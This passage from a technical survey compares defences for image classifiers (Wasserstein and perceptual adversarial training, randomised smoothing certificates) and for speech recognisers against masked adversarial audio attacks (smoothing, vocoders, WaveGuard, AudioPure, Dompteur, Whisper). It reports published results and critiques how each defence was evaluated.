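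Laidlaw and colleagues instead match attacks by how visible their changes are, which is closer to the original idea of an adversarial example. The match is only rough, since at the medium bounds viewers noticed recolouring almost four times as often as L_infinity changes. Comparing the small bounds for recolouring and LPA with the medium L_infinity and L_2 bounds would be fairer. L_p-trained networks would presumably do better under those smaller bounds, so the ImageNet-100 table may understate how well their robustness carries over to recolouring.

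Gaziv and colleagues found that what people see also depends on the network under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues showed viewers images made against networks trained on the same attack, but the accuracy tables come from images made against other networks. A careful comparison would therefore show people the same images used to attack each defended network.

It would also include an ordinary network and a purpose-trained one of the same design, which the Wasserstein test of the certified network lacked, and give the L_p size of the attacked images. If most of those images lie inside the L_p ball used in training, high accuracy shows only that the defence works within the budget it was trained for.

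## Defences built for Wasserstein and perceptual budgets

To adversarially train a network for a new threat model, a defender replaces the set of allowed perturbations and the attack that searches it. The network adapts to the examples that attack finds, so a weak attack can produce a network that only looks robust, as happened with the Wasserstein distance.

### Training on projected Sinkhorn

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* trained networks on a faster version of its attack. This version takes 50 gradient steps instead of up to 400, increases the radius during the attack, and stops at the first image that fools the network. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 76% accuracy at radius 0.1.

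A year later, *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* attacked this network again with steps that were larger and proportional to the gradient. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent as these two changes are added one at a time. The budget is the radius multiplied by the number of pixels.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 |
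| Larger steps | 81 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 |
| Larger steps, proportional to the gradient | 76 | 58 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 |

The paper doesn't state whether a pixel's three colour values are counted separately, so a budget of 100 could mean a radius of 0.098 or 0.033. Both are below 0.1, so the network's accuracy at that radius can't be close to the original 76%.

MNIST images have one channel, so a budget of 100 is a radius of 0.128. At that radius, the new attack reduced the accuracy of the Wasserstein-trained MNIST network to 39%, compared with 94% under the original attack. Wu and colleagues' exact projection reduced the accuracy of the 2019 project's MNIST network to 1.1% at a smaller radius of 0.1. An ordinary MNIST network kept 63.4% accuracy under the same attack. Training on projected Sinkhorn had therefore made the network easier to fool, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted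 to that one attack.

### Training on stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues then trained networks on examples from their Frank-Wolfe attack, which they chose for its speed. On CIFAR-10 they used a radius of 0.005 and at most 30 attack steps per image. The table gives percentage accuracy at that radius. For projected Sinkhorn, it shows the result for the strongest setting that ran without numerical failure.

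| Training | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | Frank-Wolfe | Dual projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 65.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| On projected Sinkhorn (2019) | 81.7 | 81.0 | 41.2 | 42.2 |
| On Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 56.8 |

Under projected Sinkhorn, the 2019 network looks slightly better than the new one. Under the stronger attacks, the new network does better, with a lowest accuracy of 56.8% compared with 41.2% for the 2019 network. On CIFAR-10, unlike on MNIST, even the 2019 training gave real protection compared with an ordinary network, but only at a twentieth of the radius originally claimed.

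The training radius may explain part of the difference between the two trained networks. The new network trained at the test radius, while the old one trained at radii from 0.01 to 0.38. Wu and colleagues also describe 56.8% as accuracy against all three attacks, but it is the accuracy under dual projection alone. Trying all three attacks on every image could lower it further.

On MNIST, a network trained on Frank-Wolfe adversarial examples had 59.7% accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 0.6% for the 2019 network. Its clean accuracy was 95.8%, down from 97.3%. Wu and colleagues trained it at radius 0.3 because training collapsed at 0.4 and 0.5.

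*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* also trained networks on its own attack. At a budget of 100, these networks kept 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81% on MNIST, compared with 20% and 39% for the 2019 networks. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy falls to 43% at a budget of 200 and stays there up to 1,600, a radius of at least 0.5. An attacker who can move half of an image's brightness by one pixel should do more damage than one with an eighth of that budget, so the attack has probably stopped making progress and the 43% is probably too high.

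These networks did worse than the 2019 ones when the original attack had a large budget. The paper puts this down to overfitting by the older networks, and larger networks didn't close the gap.

### Shifts, rotations and blurs

A Wasserstein budget was proposed largely because it treats small shifts and distortions as small changes, so the same team tested whether its Wasserstein-trained networks cope better with them. It applied each change at a fixed strength, with no attacker choosing the worst version. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the smallest and largest strengths.

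| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Translation 5% | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur 3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur 7 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

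On MNIST, the training made the network worse at almost everything. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on images blurred with a three-pixel kernel from 35.1% to 69.5%. The paper calls blur on CIFAR-10 the only case in which the defence works, although the trained network is also 6.5 percentage points more accurate on images rotated by 20°. It does no better on shifted images, but the ordinary network already rarely fails on those.

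The blur result is encouraging, but it isn't clear that the Wasserstein budget caused the improvement. The experiment included no network trained on L_p attacks, and such a network might have improved too. The size of the Wasserstein distance also doesn't explain why the training helped with a three-pixel blur but not a 5° rotation, since both have an average distance of 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

The paper gives two reasons for the poor results. Adversarial training doesn't yet protect against a large enough radius, and a Wasserstein budget allows far more than shifts and blurs, so much of the training goes into resisting changes that nature doesn't produce. One proposed remedy is to limit how much the movements of brightness differ from each other. If $r_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ and $\Pi_{ij}$ the share of brightness that moves from $i$ to $j$, the variance of the movements is

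$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\|r_j-r_i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}(r_j-r_i)\Big\|^2$$

If the whole image shifts one pixel to the right, both terms are 1 and the variance is 0. If half the brightness moves one pixel left and half one pixel right, the second term is 0 and the variance is 1. A limit on the variance would allow the shift and exclude many scattered changes with the same transport cost. However, the constraint isn't convex, so it doesn't fit easily into the existing projections. The limit also suits translations better than rotations, which move opposite sides of the image in opposite directions.

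A cruder alternative is to smooth the gradient before each attack step, so that neighbouring pixels change together. The paper tests neither idea.

### Why interval bounds fail

Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, and the usual methods for proving robustness are hard to apply to a Wasserstein budget. Many certified defences start with a range of possible values for each pixel and use it to compute a range for every unit in each successive layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

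Under an L_infinity budget of 2/255, the starting ranges are narrow and describe the threat model exactly, because the attacker can change every pixel by two levels at once. They describe a Wasserstein threat model very poorly. Even a small Wasserstein budget can empty or fill any single pixel, so every pixel's range runs from black to white, but the attacker can do this to only a few pixels at a time. The ranges don't include that limit, so the proof has to hold for every possible image.

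Suppose a unit in the network computes the average brightness of the image. A Wasserstein attack only moves brightness between pixels, so it can't change this average. Interval bounds still allow the unit to take any value from 0 to 1.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* points out that part of the machinery does carry over. One family of proofs requires the defender to solve

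$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal B(x,\epsilon)}\ -x'^{\top}y$$

for a fixed list of numbers $y$, where $\mathcal B(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of allowed images. A simpler version of projected Sinkhorn can do this for a Wasserstein budget. But the same proofs also need a range for the input of each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, and they get those ranges from interval bounds. L_0 and L_1 budgets cause the same difficulty, since an attacker can spend much of the budget on any one pixel.

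### Flows between neighbouring pixels

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it doesn't track ranges through the network. In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) used it to build what they describe as the first certified defence for this threat model. They describe a change by how much brightness flows between neighbouring pixels, and add the random noise to those flows.

Each pixel has a link to the pixel below it and another to the pixel on its right, except at the edges of the image. A 28-by-28 digit has 1,512 such links. A flow plan $\delta$ assigns a number to every link, positive for brightness flowing down or to the right and negative for the reverse. Applying the plan to an image $x$ gives

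$$\Delta(x,\delta)_{i,j}=x_{i,j}+\delta^{\text{vert}}_{i-1,j}-\delta^{\text{vert}}_{i,j}+\delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j-1}-\delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j}$$

so each pixel gains what flows in from above and the left, and loses what flows out below and to the right.

The smallest total flow that turns one image into another equals the Wasserstein distance between them, provided that transport cost counts steps along the grid:

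$$W(x,x')=\min_{\delta:\,\Delta(x,\delta)=x'}\|\delta\|_1$$

To see why, take a transport plan that moves 0.1 of the brightness two pixels right and one down, for a total of 0.3 (brightness times distance). The same brightness can travel one link at a time, with a flow of 0.1 on each of three links, which also totals 0.3. If two moves use a link in opposite directions, their flows cancel, which can only reduce the total. The smallest total flow is therefore no larger than the Wasserstein distance. It is also no smaller, because a minimal flow has no loops and so splits into paths from pixels that lose brightness to pixels that gain it. Those paths form a transport plan with the same total.

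In a single row of pixels, only one flow plan turns one image into another. On a grid, brightness can move by different routes, so the formula takes the minimum over all possible flow plans.

A Wasserstein budget on images is now an L_1 budget on flows, for which smoothing certificates already existed. The defender smooths the classifier by adding Laplace noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the flow on every link. A flow of total size $\rho$ can then change the probability of any class by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$. In the worst case, the leading class's probability falls by that factor and the combined probability of the other classes rises by it, so the prediction is safe as long as the odds in favour of the leading class are at least $e^{2\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$.

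One adjustment remains. A diagonal step costs 2 along the grid but only 1.41 under the usual Euclidean cost, so Levine and Feizi divide the radius by $\sqrt2$. If the leading class wins a share $p$ of the votes, the certified radius under the usual cost is

$$\rho_2=\frac{\sigma}{4}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, this is 0.0115.

### Noise on a patch

A defender could also add Laplace noise to the pixels and convert the resulting L_1 certificate into a Wasserstein one. Moving brightness from one pixel to another changes both by the amount moved, so the L_1 change is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. For the same $\sigma$ and $p$, the converted radius is smaller than the one from noise on flows by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The difference was larger in the MNIST experiments, where the best median radius was 0.0132 with noise on flows and 0.0062 with noise on pixels.

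Levine and Feizi explain the extra gain by looking at the total brightness of a patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels, which a classifier might use to detect part of a digit. Noise on pixels adds $k^2$ independent terms to this total, each with variance $\sigma^2$, so the total has a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$. Noise on flows changes the total only through links that cross the patch's border, because a link inside the patch moves brightness from one of its pixels to another. There are $k$ links across each of the four sides, so the variance is $4k\sigma^2$.

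For a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, that is $32\sigma^2$ instead of $64\sigma^2$. The two are equal for a 4 by 4 patch, and noise on flows is worse for a single pixel, at $4\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. The method therefore suits classifiers that depend on larger areas. At $\sigma=0.01$, the network classified 94.95% of noisy digits correctly with noise on flows and 89.32% with noise on pixels, so noise on flows seems to lose less information.

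### How much the certificate covers

The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are certified for the correct class. At the best noise levels, it was 0.0132 on MNIST, with 98.0% accuracy, and 0.000223 on CIFAR-10, with 77.6% accuracy. For a digit with the total brightness of 100 white pixels, the MNIST radius covers moving 1.3 white pixels' worth of brightness by one pixel. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, the radius covers moving less than a quarter of one pixel's brightness the same distance. The smallest radius in the CIFAR-10 tests by Wu and colleagues was 0.001, more than four times the median certified radius.

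Sampling limits some of these radii. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 noisy copies to estimate each vote share at 95% confidence. Even if all the copies get the same label, the estimate can guarantee a share of only about 0.9997, which caps the radius at about $2.03\sigma$. At the lowest noise levels, the reported medians (0.0101 on MNIST and 0.000101 on CIFAR-10) equal this cap. More copies would raise the cap, but slowly, because the radius depends on the logarithm of the odds.

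Levine and Feizi also attacked the smoothed MNIST network, and the median radius needed to fool it was about a hundred times the certified radius. They used the 2019 attack, averaging its gradient over 128 noisy copies. Later results against Wasserstein-trained networks show that this attack can badly underestimate a network's weakness, so the true gap could be much smaller. Their comparison with other defences is uncertain for the same reason. On MNIST, smoothing did better than Wasserstein adversarial training at small radii and worse at large ones. The certificates don't depend on any attack, so the stronger attacks of 2020 don't affect them.

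### Perceptual adversarial training

For perceptual budgets, Laidlaw and colleagues use the same objective as Mądry and colleagues, minimising the loss on the worst allowed change to each training image, but limit that change by LPIPS. The distance can use activations from a fixed AlexNet or from the classifier itself. With the classifier's own activations, the distance changes during training, so in the first epochs it comes from a network that has learned almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this because even an untrained network gives distances that match viewers' judgements better than L_2 does.

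The full Lagrangian attack, LPA, runs five series of gradient steps, which would make training slow. Fast-LPA, the version used for training, runs one series and raises the penalty weight from 1 to 10 during it. It also skips the final projection, so some images end up outside the bound, which would invalidate a test but does little harm in training. With ten steps, Fast-LPA needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes when the classifier is also used to compute the distance, compared with ten of each for PGD.

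The table shows the percentage accuracy of several CIFAR-10 networks. The first row combines four networks, each tested on the attack it trained on. The second row shows one network trained on whichever of those four attacks raised its loss most. Jin and Rinard's manifold regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss and uses no attacks.

| Training | Clean | L_infinity | L_2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | PPGD | LPA |
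|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same attack | 85.0–93.4 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 53.9 | 65.0 | – | – |
| On the worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 26.6 | 9.8 |

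With AlexNet supplying the distance, perceptual training gave higher accuracy under warping (StAdv) and recolouring (ReColorAdv) than training on those attacks directly, although it used neither attack. Under L_infinity and L_2 attacks, its accuracy was about 20 and 15 points lower, respectively, than that of networks trained on those attacks. Its clean accuracy was also 23 points lower than with ordinary training. When the classifier's own activations supplied the distance, clean accuracy fell by only 12 points, but the classifier was less robust to warping.

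Against an attacker who could choose among the four attacks, the perceptually trained network that used its own activations kept 21.9% accuracy, and the one that used AlexNet's kept 27.8%. A network trained on the worst of the four attacks kept 21.4%. The lower perceptual score is barely higher than that, but perceptual training took a quarter of the time and didn't need a list of attacks in advance.

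The case is stronger on ImageNet-100, where the network trained with AlexNet distances practically matched the L_2-trained one on clean images (75.7% and 75.3%) and under the L_infinity, L_2 and JPEG attacks. It did 16 points better under warping and 10 points better under recolouring. However, both networks were more than 13 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the broader protection to the way LPIPS measures distance. Across images from five kinds of attack, they found that similarly visible changes had similar LPIPS distances, so a single moderate bound covers all five. They also report that perceptual training lowered relative error on common corruptions, such as noise and blur, compared with other adversarial training. Relative error is the accuracy a network loses from its clean level, so it favours networks with lower clean accuracy.

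### Failure under the strongest perceptual attack

Perceptual training does not make networks robust within the budget used for training, since LPA reduces even the best networks to less than 10% accuracy. Visible changes explain only part of this vulnerability, because LPA still succeeds on most images at a smaller bound, where viewers seldom notice the changes.

Part of the cause may be that the network trains on changes limited by its own activations but is tested on changes limited by AlexNet's. Training with AlexNet distances instead raised accuracy against LPA from 2.1% to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 2.4% to 1.6% on ImageNet-100.

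The weakness of Fast-LPA may matter more. Wasserstein training improved when Wu and colleagues used a stronger attack, and perceptual training could improve in the same way with the full LPA, though this would take about five times as many passes per image. Training on attacks may not be the only way to gain robustness. The manifold-regularised network kept 9.1% accuracy under LPA, almost as much as the best perceptually trained network, and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

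## Speech defences tested against masked attacks

Masked attacks, which keep their perturbations below the masking threshold, are hard to hear but easily disrupted. Carlini and Wagner had noticed the same weakness in attacks that ignore masking, where random noise too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording destroyed the hidden sentence. Almost any audio processing therefore looks like a good defence until the attacker accounts for it. A fair test needs an attack that is adaptive, meaning designed with full knowledge of the defence, and that also tries to stay below the masking threshold. Few published tests meet both conditions.

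### Drowning the perturbation in noise

Randomised smoothing, a defence adapted from image work, adds white noise to the recording before recognition. White noise is about equally strong at every frequency and moment, while a masked perturbation must follow the masking threshold, which is high under loud sounds and very low in pauses.

Suppose samples run from −1 to 1 and the loudest component of a recording is a 1 kHz tone of amplitude 0.1. The masking model of Qin and colleagues puts that tone at 96 dB. On the same scale, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is about 51 dB in each frequency bin. In a pause, the model limits a perturbation at 1 kHz to 3.4 dB, so the noise has more than 200 times the sound pressure of the largest perturbation allowed. While the tone is playing, the limit at neighbouring frequencies is almost 90 dB, and the noise hardly affects a perturbation that loud.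 Smoothing can therefore drown out perturbations in the pauses, but not those masked by loud sounds.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested the masked attack of Qin and colleagues on two recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, DeepSpeech 2 and the newer, more accurate Espresso. As defences, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at test time, trained the recognisers on noisy speech, or did both. They also tried a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from a compressed description of the sound.

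The table gives word error rates in per cent. The "spoken" rate compares the transcript with what the speaker said, and the "target" rate compares it with the attacker's sentence, so a good defence keeps the spoken rate low and the target rate high.

| Defence | DeepSpeech 2, no attack | Attacked: spoken | Attacked: target | Espresso, no attack | Attacked: spoken | Attacked: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
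| None | 10.9 | 102.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Noise at test time | 20.9 | 98.8 | 80.1 | 11.9 | 103.0 | 24.7 |
| Noise in training | 13.2 | 97.2 | 82.6 | 5.6 | 99.7 | 12.6 |
| Noise in both | 14.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 | 5.6 | 98.7 | 26.4 |
| Vocoder | 14.1 | 48.0 | 101.8 | 5.3 | 37.4 | 100.1 |
| Noise in training, vocoder | 17.0 | 37.2 | 102.4 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

On Espresso, most of the attacker's words still came through the noise. On DeepSpeech 2 most were lost, but so were the speaker's.

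These results may overstate how well the defence works. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, point out that the test of smoothing didn't use an adaptive attack. The attack on DeepSpeech 2 also started from an L_infinity limit of only 0.01 and had at most 100 steps to find the target sentence. When Olivier and Raj attacked their own defended version of DeepSpeech 2 without a fixed limit on the perturbation, the word error rate measured against the target sentence was only 6% to 8%.

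The attack may also have hidden its perturbations poorly. On DeepSpeech 2, the stage that applies the masking penalty ran for at most 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.0000008. If each step moves a sample by about that amount, as it does with many common optimisers, the whole stage could change a sample by only about 0.00002. For Espresso, the starting limit on the perturbation was 0.75, three quarters of the largest possible sample value, and Żelasko and colleagues themselves mention the high magnitude of that attack. They report no listening test.

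### Voting on the words

Smoothing normally returns the majority answer, but a hundred noisy copies of a sentence typically give a hundred different transcripts. Olivier and Raj therefore vote word by word with ROVER, a program for combining the outputs of several speech recognisers. It aligns the transcripts and keeps the most frequent word at each position. If three copies give "open the store", "open a door" and "over the door", the vote produces the correct sentence, "open the door", even though each transcript contains an error.

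The defence uses 16 copies, because voting time grows faster than the number of copies. Without noise, the DeepSpeech 2 model had a word error rate of 9.7% on LibriSpeech. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised this to 27%, and a standard deviation of 0.02 raised it to 63%. Extra training on noisy speech, combined with the vote, lowered these rates to 9% and 12% respectively.

An adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged the gradient over 16 noisy runs of the defended recogniser at every step. It still produced nearly all the target words, but it needed a much stronger perturbation. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27 dB for the undefended recogniser to 14 dB with the weaker noise and 8 dB with the stronger. The perturbation's sound pressure rose from about 4% of the speech's to 20% and 40%.

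Olivier and Raj also ran the masked attack but published sound samples instead of results, reasoning that masking changes how people perceive a perturbation and doesn't improve its signal-to-noise ratio. But masked attacks are designed around perception, and their claim that the defence resists every attack with inaudible noise also depends on what people can hear. They treat noise as typically hard to hear when the ratio is above 20 to 25 dB. In the masking model, the threshold beside a 1 kHz tone peaks only 8.4 dB below the tone, so a well-placed perturbation could be inaudible at a ratio of 14 dB. A click in a pause could be obvious even at 40 dB. A perturbation at 8 dB would be much harder to hide, but only a listening test could show whether people would hear it.

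### What an L_2 certificate guarantees for sound

The same paper extends the smoothing certificate to transcripts. Suppose that, when noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added, the recogniser's output is within a chosen word error rate of some sentence with probability at least $p>0.5$. Then the output stays that close to the sentence more than half the time after any change to the audio whose L_2 length is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the same radius as for an image classifier.

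With $\sigma=0.02$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 0.047. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, so the added noise has an $L_2$ norm of about 8, or 170 times the radius, and the guarantee covers only changes far weaker than the noise. Olivier and Raj didn't compute certificates for their recognisers because certifying each sentence would take tens of thousands of runs.

The radius is also a poor guide to what people hear. A 1 kHz tone that lasts a tenth of a second and has an L_2 length of 0.047 has an amplitude of 0.0016, or about 60 dB in the earlier example. A listener would hear it clearly in a pause but miss it beside the loud tone, and the certificate does not distinguish the two cases. A change that stays hidden beneath the loud tone for all ten seconds could be more than 200 times the certified length.

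As a possible improvement, Olivier and Raj suggest combining their method with noise shaped to counter masked attacks, an idea they credit to Mendes and Hogan.

### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training is harder to apply to speech because attacks on recognisers are slow. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), 200 steps of PGD against a mid-sized version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper took two minutes for one typical utterance on a fast graphics card. Ten steps, the usual number in image training, would take about six seconds. If utterances average 12 seconds, a 960-hour training set contains 288,000 utterances, and attacking each one once with ten steps would take 20 days on that card. Masked attacks can need thousands of steps, so training on them would take far longer. None of the defences covered here trains a recogniser that way.

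### Rebuilding the sound

The vocoder in the table above reduces a recording to the strength of each frequency band over time, with the bands spaced roughly as in human hearing. A network trained on clean speech then generates a new waveform from this. The defence completely removed the attacker's sentence from the output of both recognisers. It worked best on an Espresso recogniser trained with noise, where the word error rate for the spoken sentence was 15.8% under attack.

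In that test, the attacker didn't know about the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues then computed the masked attack's gradient through the vocoder and DeepSpeech 2 together. The word error rate measured against the spoken sentence rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, while the rate measured against the attacker's target fell only from 102.4% to 93.0%. The attack could therefore ruin the transcript, but it couldn't make it match the target. This is a rare test of a speech defence against an attack that is both masked and adaptive, although the attack's small number of steps and doubtful masking limit what the results can show. They didn't repeat the test on Espresso because of the computing time.

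Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, use similar processing to detect attacks instead of undoing them. Their system transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. They tried five transformations:

- lowering the sampling rate and raising it again
- rounding samples to 6 bits
- weakening the lowest and highest frequencies
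- reducing the sound to frequency bands and rebuilding it, without a trained vocoder
- linear predictive coding, which describes each short stretch of sound by the settings of a simple model of the vocal tract

Detection accuracy was 99% or 100% with every transformation against Qin and colleagues' masked attack on the recogniser Lingvo. The masked perturbation was also the easiest to undo of the four kinds tested. In one example, the attack turned "this is no place for you" into "hey google", and four of the five transformations restored the original sentence exactly.

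The attacker in that test did not know about the detector. An adaptive attacker must make the recogniser output the target sentence both before and after the transformation, so Hussain and colleagues added the two recognition losses and ran the attack on DeepSpeech under an L_infinity limit. The table shows the average peak of the perturbations that defeated each version of the detector, on a scale where audio samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. They count a detector as defeated when it ranks attacked recordings as no more suspicious than clean ones.

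| Transformation | Peak of the perturbation | Relative to the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (recogniser alone) | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Weaker low and high frequencies | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Frequency bands and back | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

The first three transformations gave little protection. The last two forced the attacker to use a perturbation more than 25 times as large as the one needed to fool the undefended recogniser. Hussain and colleagues conclude that only an audible attack can get past these two. This is probably right for attacks with a single L_infinity limit like theirs, but they didn't test a masked attack that knew about the detector.

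*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AudioPure, a more recent defence that applies diffusion purification to sound. It adds a little noise to the waveform, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The main tests use single spoken digits, so the task is to choose one of ten classes rather than transcribe a sentence. The adaptive attack computes its gradient through the whole purification process. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, and the attacked columns use 100 PGD steps. The L_2 budget of 0.253 is the L_2 norm of a perturbation that changes each of 16,000 samples by 0.002.

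| Defence | No attack | L_infinity 0.002 | L_2 0.253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on L_infinity | 100 | 71 | 65 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 |

Adversarial training works for speech on this scale, and some of its robustness carries over from L_infinity to L_2. AudioPure does better under both attacks, but the number of noise steps it uses has to suit the size of the perturbation. Under a ten-step attack at 0.002, its accuracy was 89% with three steps of added noise and 67% with ten, because the extra noise erased some of the speech. At a budget of 0.016, accuracy was 53% with three steps and 69% with five. A masked perturbation can be large under a vowel and tiny in a pause, so using the same number of steps for the whole recording would probably work poorly. The main experiments don't include a masked attack.

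### Dompteur: making attacks audible

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that an attacker with full access to a recogniser will find a way to fool it, so they try to make sure that people can hear the attack.

Ordinary recognisers learn from everything in their training recordings, including sounds that people can't hear, and masked attacks exploit this. Dompteur deletes such sounds first. For each frame $n$ and frequency $k$, it compares the level $S$ of the sound with the masking threshold $H$:

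$$M(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It then multiplies the spectrum by $M$, which removes every component marked 0. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. The team trained Kaldi, the recogniser targeted by the first masked attacks, from scratch on speech filtered this way.

The margin $\Phi$ sets how strict the filter is. At 0 dB, the filter removes only sounds that the masking model predicts are inaudible. At 12 dB, it also removes sounds up to 12 dB above the masking threshold, many of which people can hear.

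A masked perturbation can survive the filter at 0 dB because the filter deletes perturbations only where the speech itself is weak. If the speech reaches 70 dB in a bin where the threshold is 50 dB, and the attacker adds a 45 dB component, the total remains far above the threshold, so the filter keeps the bin and the perturbation in it.

On 333 test sentences, ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90%. Dompteur had 6.10% at a margin of 0 dB and 7.83% at 14 dB. Limiting the frequency band without the masking filter lowered the rate slightly, to 5.55%. When ordinary Kaldi received speech with the inaudible parts removed, its error rate rose to 8.74%, so it had been relying on sounds that people can't hear. Dompteur's rate rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% when it received speech that hadn't gone through the masking filter.

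The original masked attack on Kaldi never succeeded against Dompteur. Eisenhofer and colleagues then built an adaptive attack that computes its gradient through both filters. They ran it on 50 recordings with the target "send secret financial report", using four step sizes, and kept the least noisy successful attack for each recording. A negative signal-to-noise ratio, again averaged over short segments, means the perturbation is stronger than the speech.

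| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without masking | 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, with masking | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, 9 dB | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB | 0 | – |

Removing only inaudible sound (a margin of 0 dB) did little to stop the attacker. Every attack succeeded, with noise only 2.4 dB stronger than in the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. When the team hid commands in music, the noise at this setting was 3 dB weaker than without the defence. The protection comes from the strict settings, which also remove sounds that people can hear.

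At the 12 dB setting, the perturbation had about six times the sound pressure of the speech. The paper's headline result, an average noise increase of 24.33 dB, compares this setting with the masked attack on Kaldi, so the Dompteur average is based on only two successful attacks.

A better attack might do more damage, because this one sets the gradient to zero wherever the filter deletes a component, so the gradient can't show that making the component louder would bring it back. That may be why, at a margin of 6 dB, large steps succeeded 43 times and the smallest steps only 10. The adaptive attack also has no term that rewards staying below the masking threshold. Its noise levels therefore don't show how quiet an attack could be if it hid noise in loud bins, where the filter leaves room for masked sound.

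### Dompteur's listening test

To check that people could hear the attacks, the team had 355 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rate two clips each of speech, music and birdsong. Each clip came in six versions:

- the original
- a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi
- adaptive attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB
- a deliberately noisier version

The team chose clips for which the attack at 12 dB was least noisy, which favours the attacker. Participants scored sound quality from 0 to 100, and a control question excluded anyone who couldn't tell the original from the noisiest version.

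The version participants heard explained 82% of the variation in scores for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur forces perturbations into the audible range. There is little doubt of this at 12 dB. But the overall statistical test covers all six versions together, and the control question ensured that participants could tell at least two of them apart, so the test was almost certain to find a difference. It doesn't show that an attack at 0 dB sounds worse than a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, the comparison for which a listening test would add most to the noise measurements.

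### Whisper

Most of these tests used recognisers trained on at most about a thousand hours of speech. The multilingual versions of Whisper, released in 2022, were trained on about 680,000 hours and cope well with ordinary background noise. Olivier and Raj tested whether these models also resist attacks, and compared them with a SpeechBrain toolkit recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech.

The table gives word error rates in per cent for random noise as strong as the speech and for an untargeted attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB. An untargeted attack only has to cause transcription errors. The last column gives the number of recordings transcribed as "OK Google, browse to evil.com" under a targeted attack.

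| Recogniser | No attack | Random noise | Untargeted attack | Targeted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 17 of 17 |
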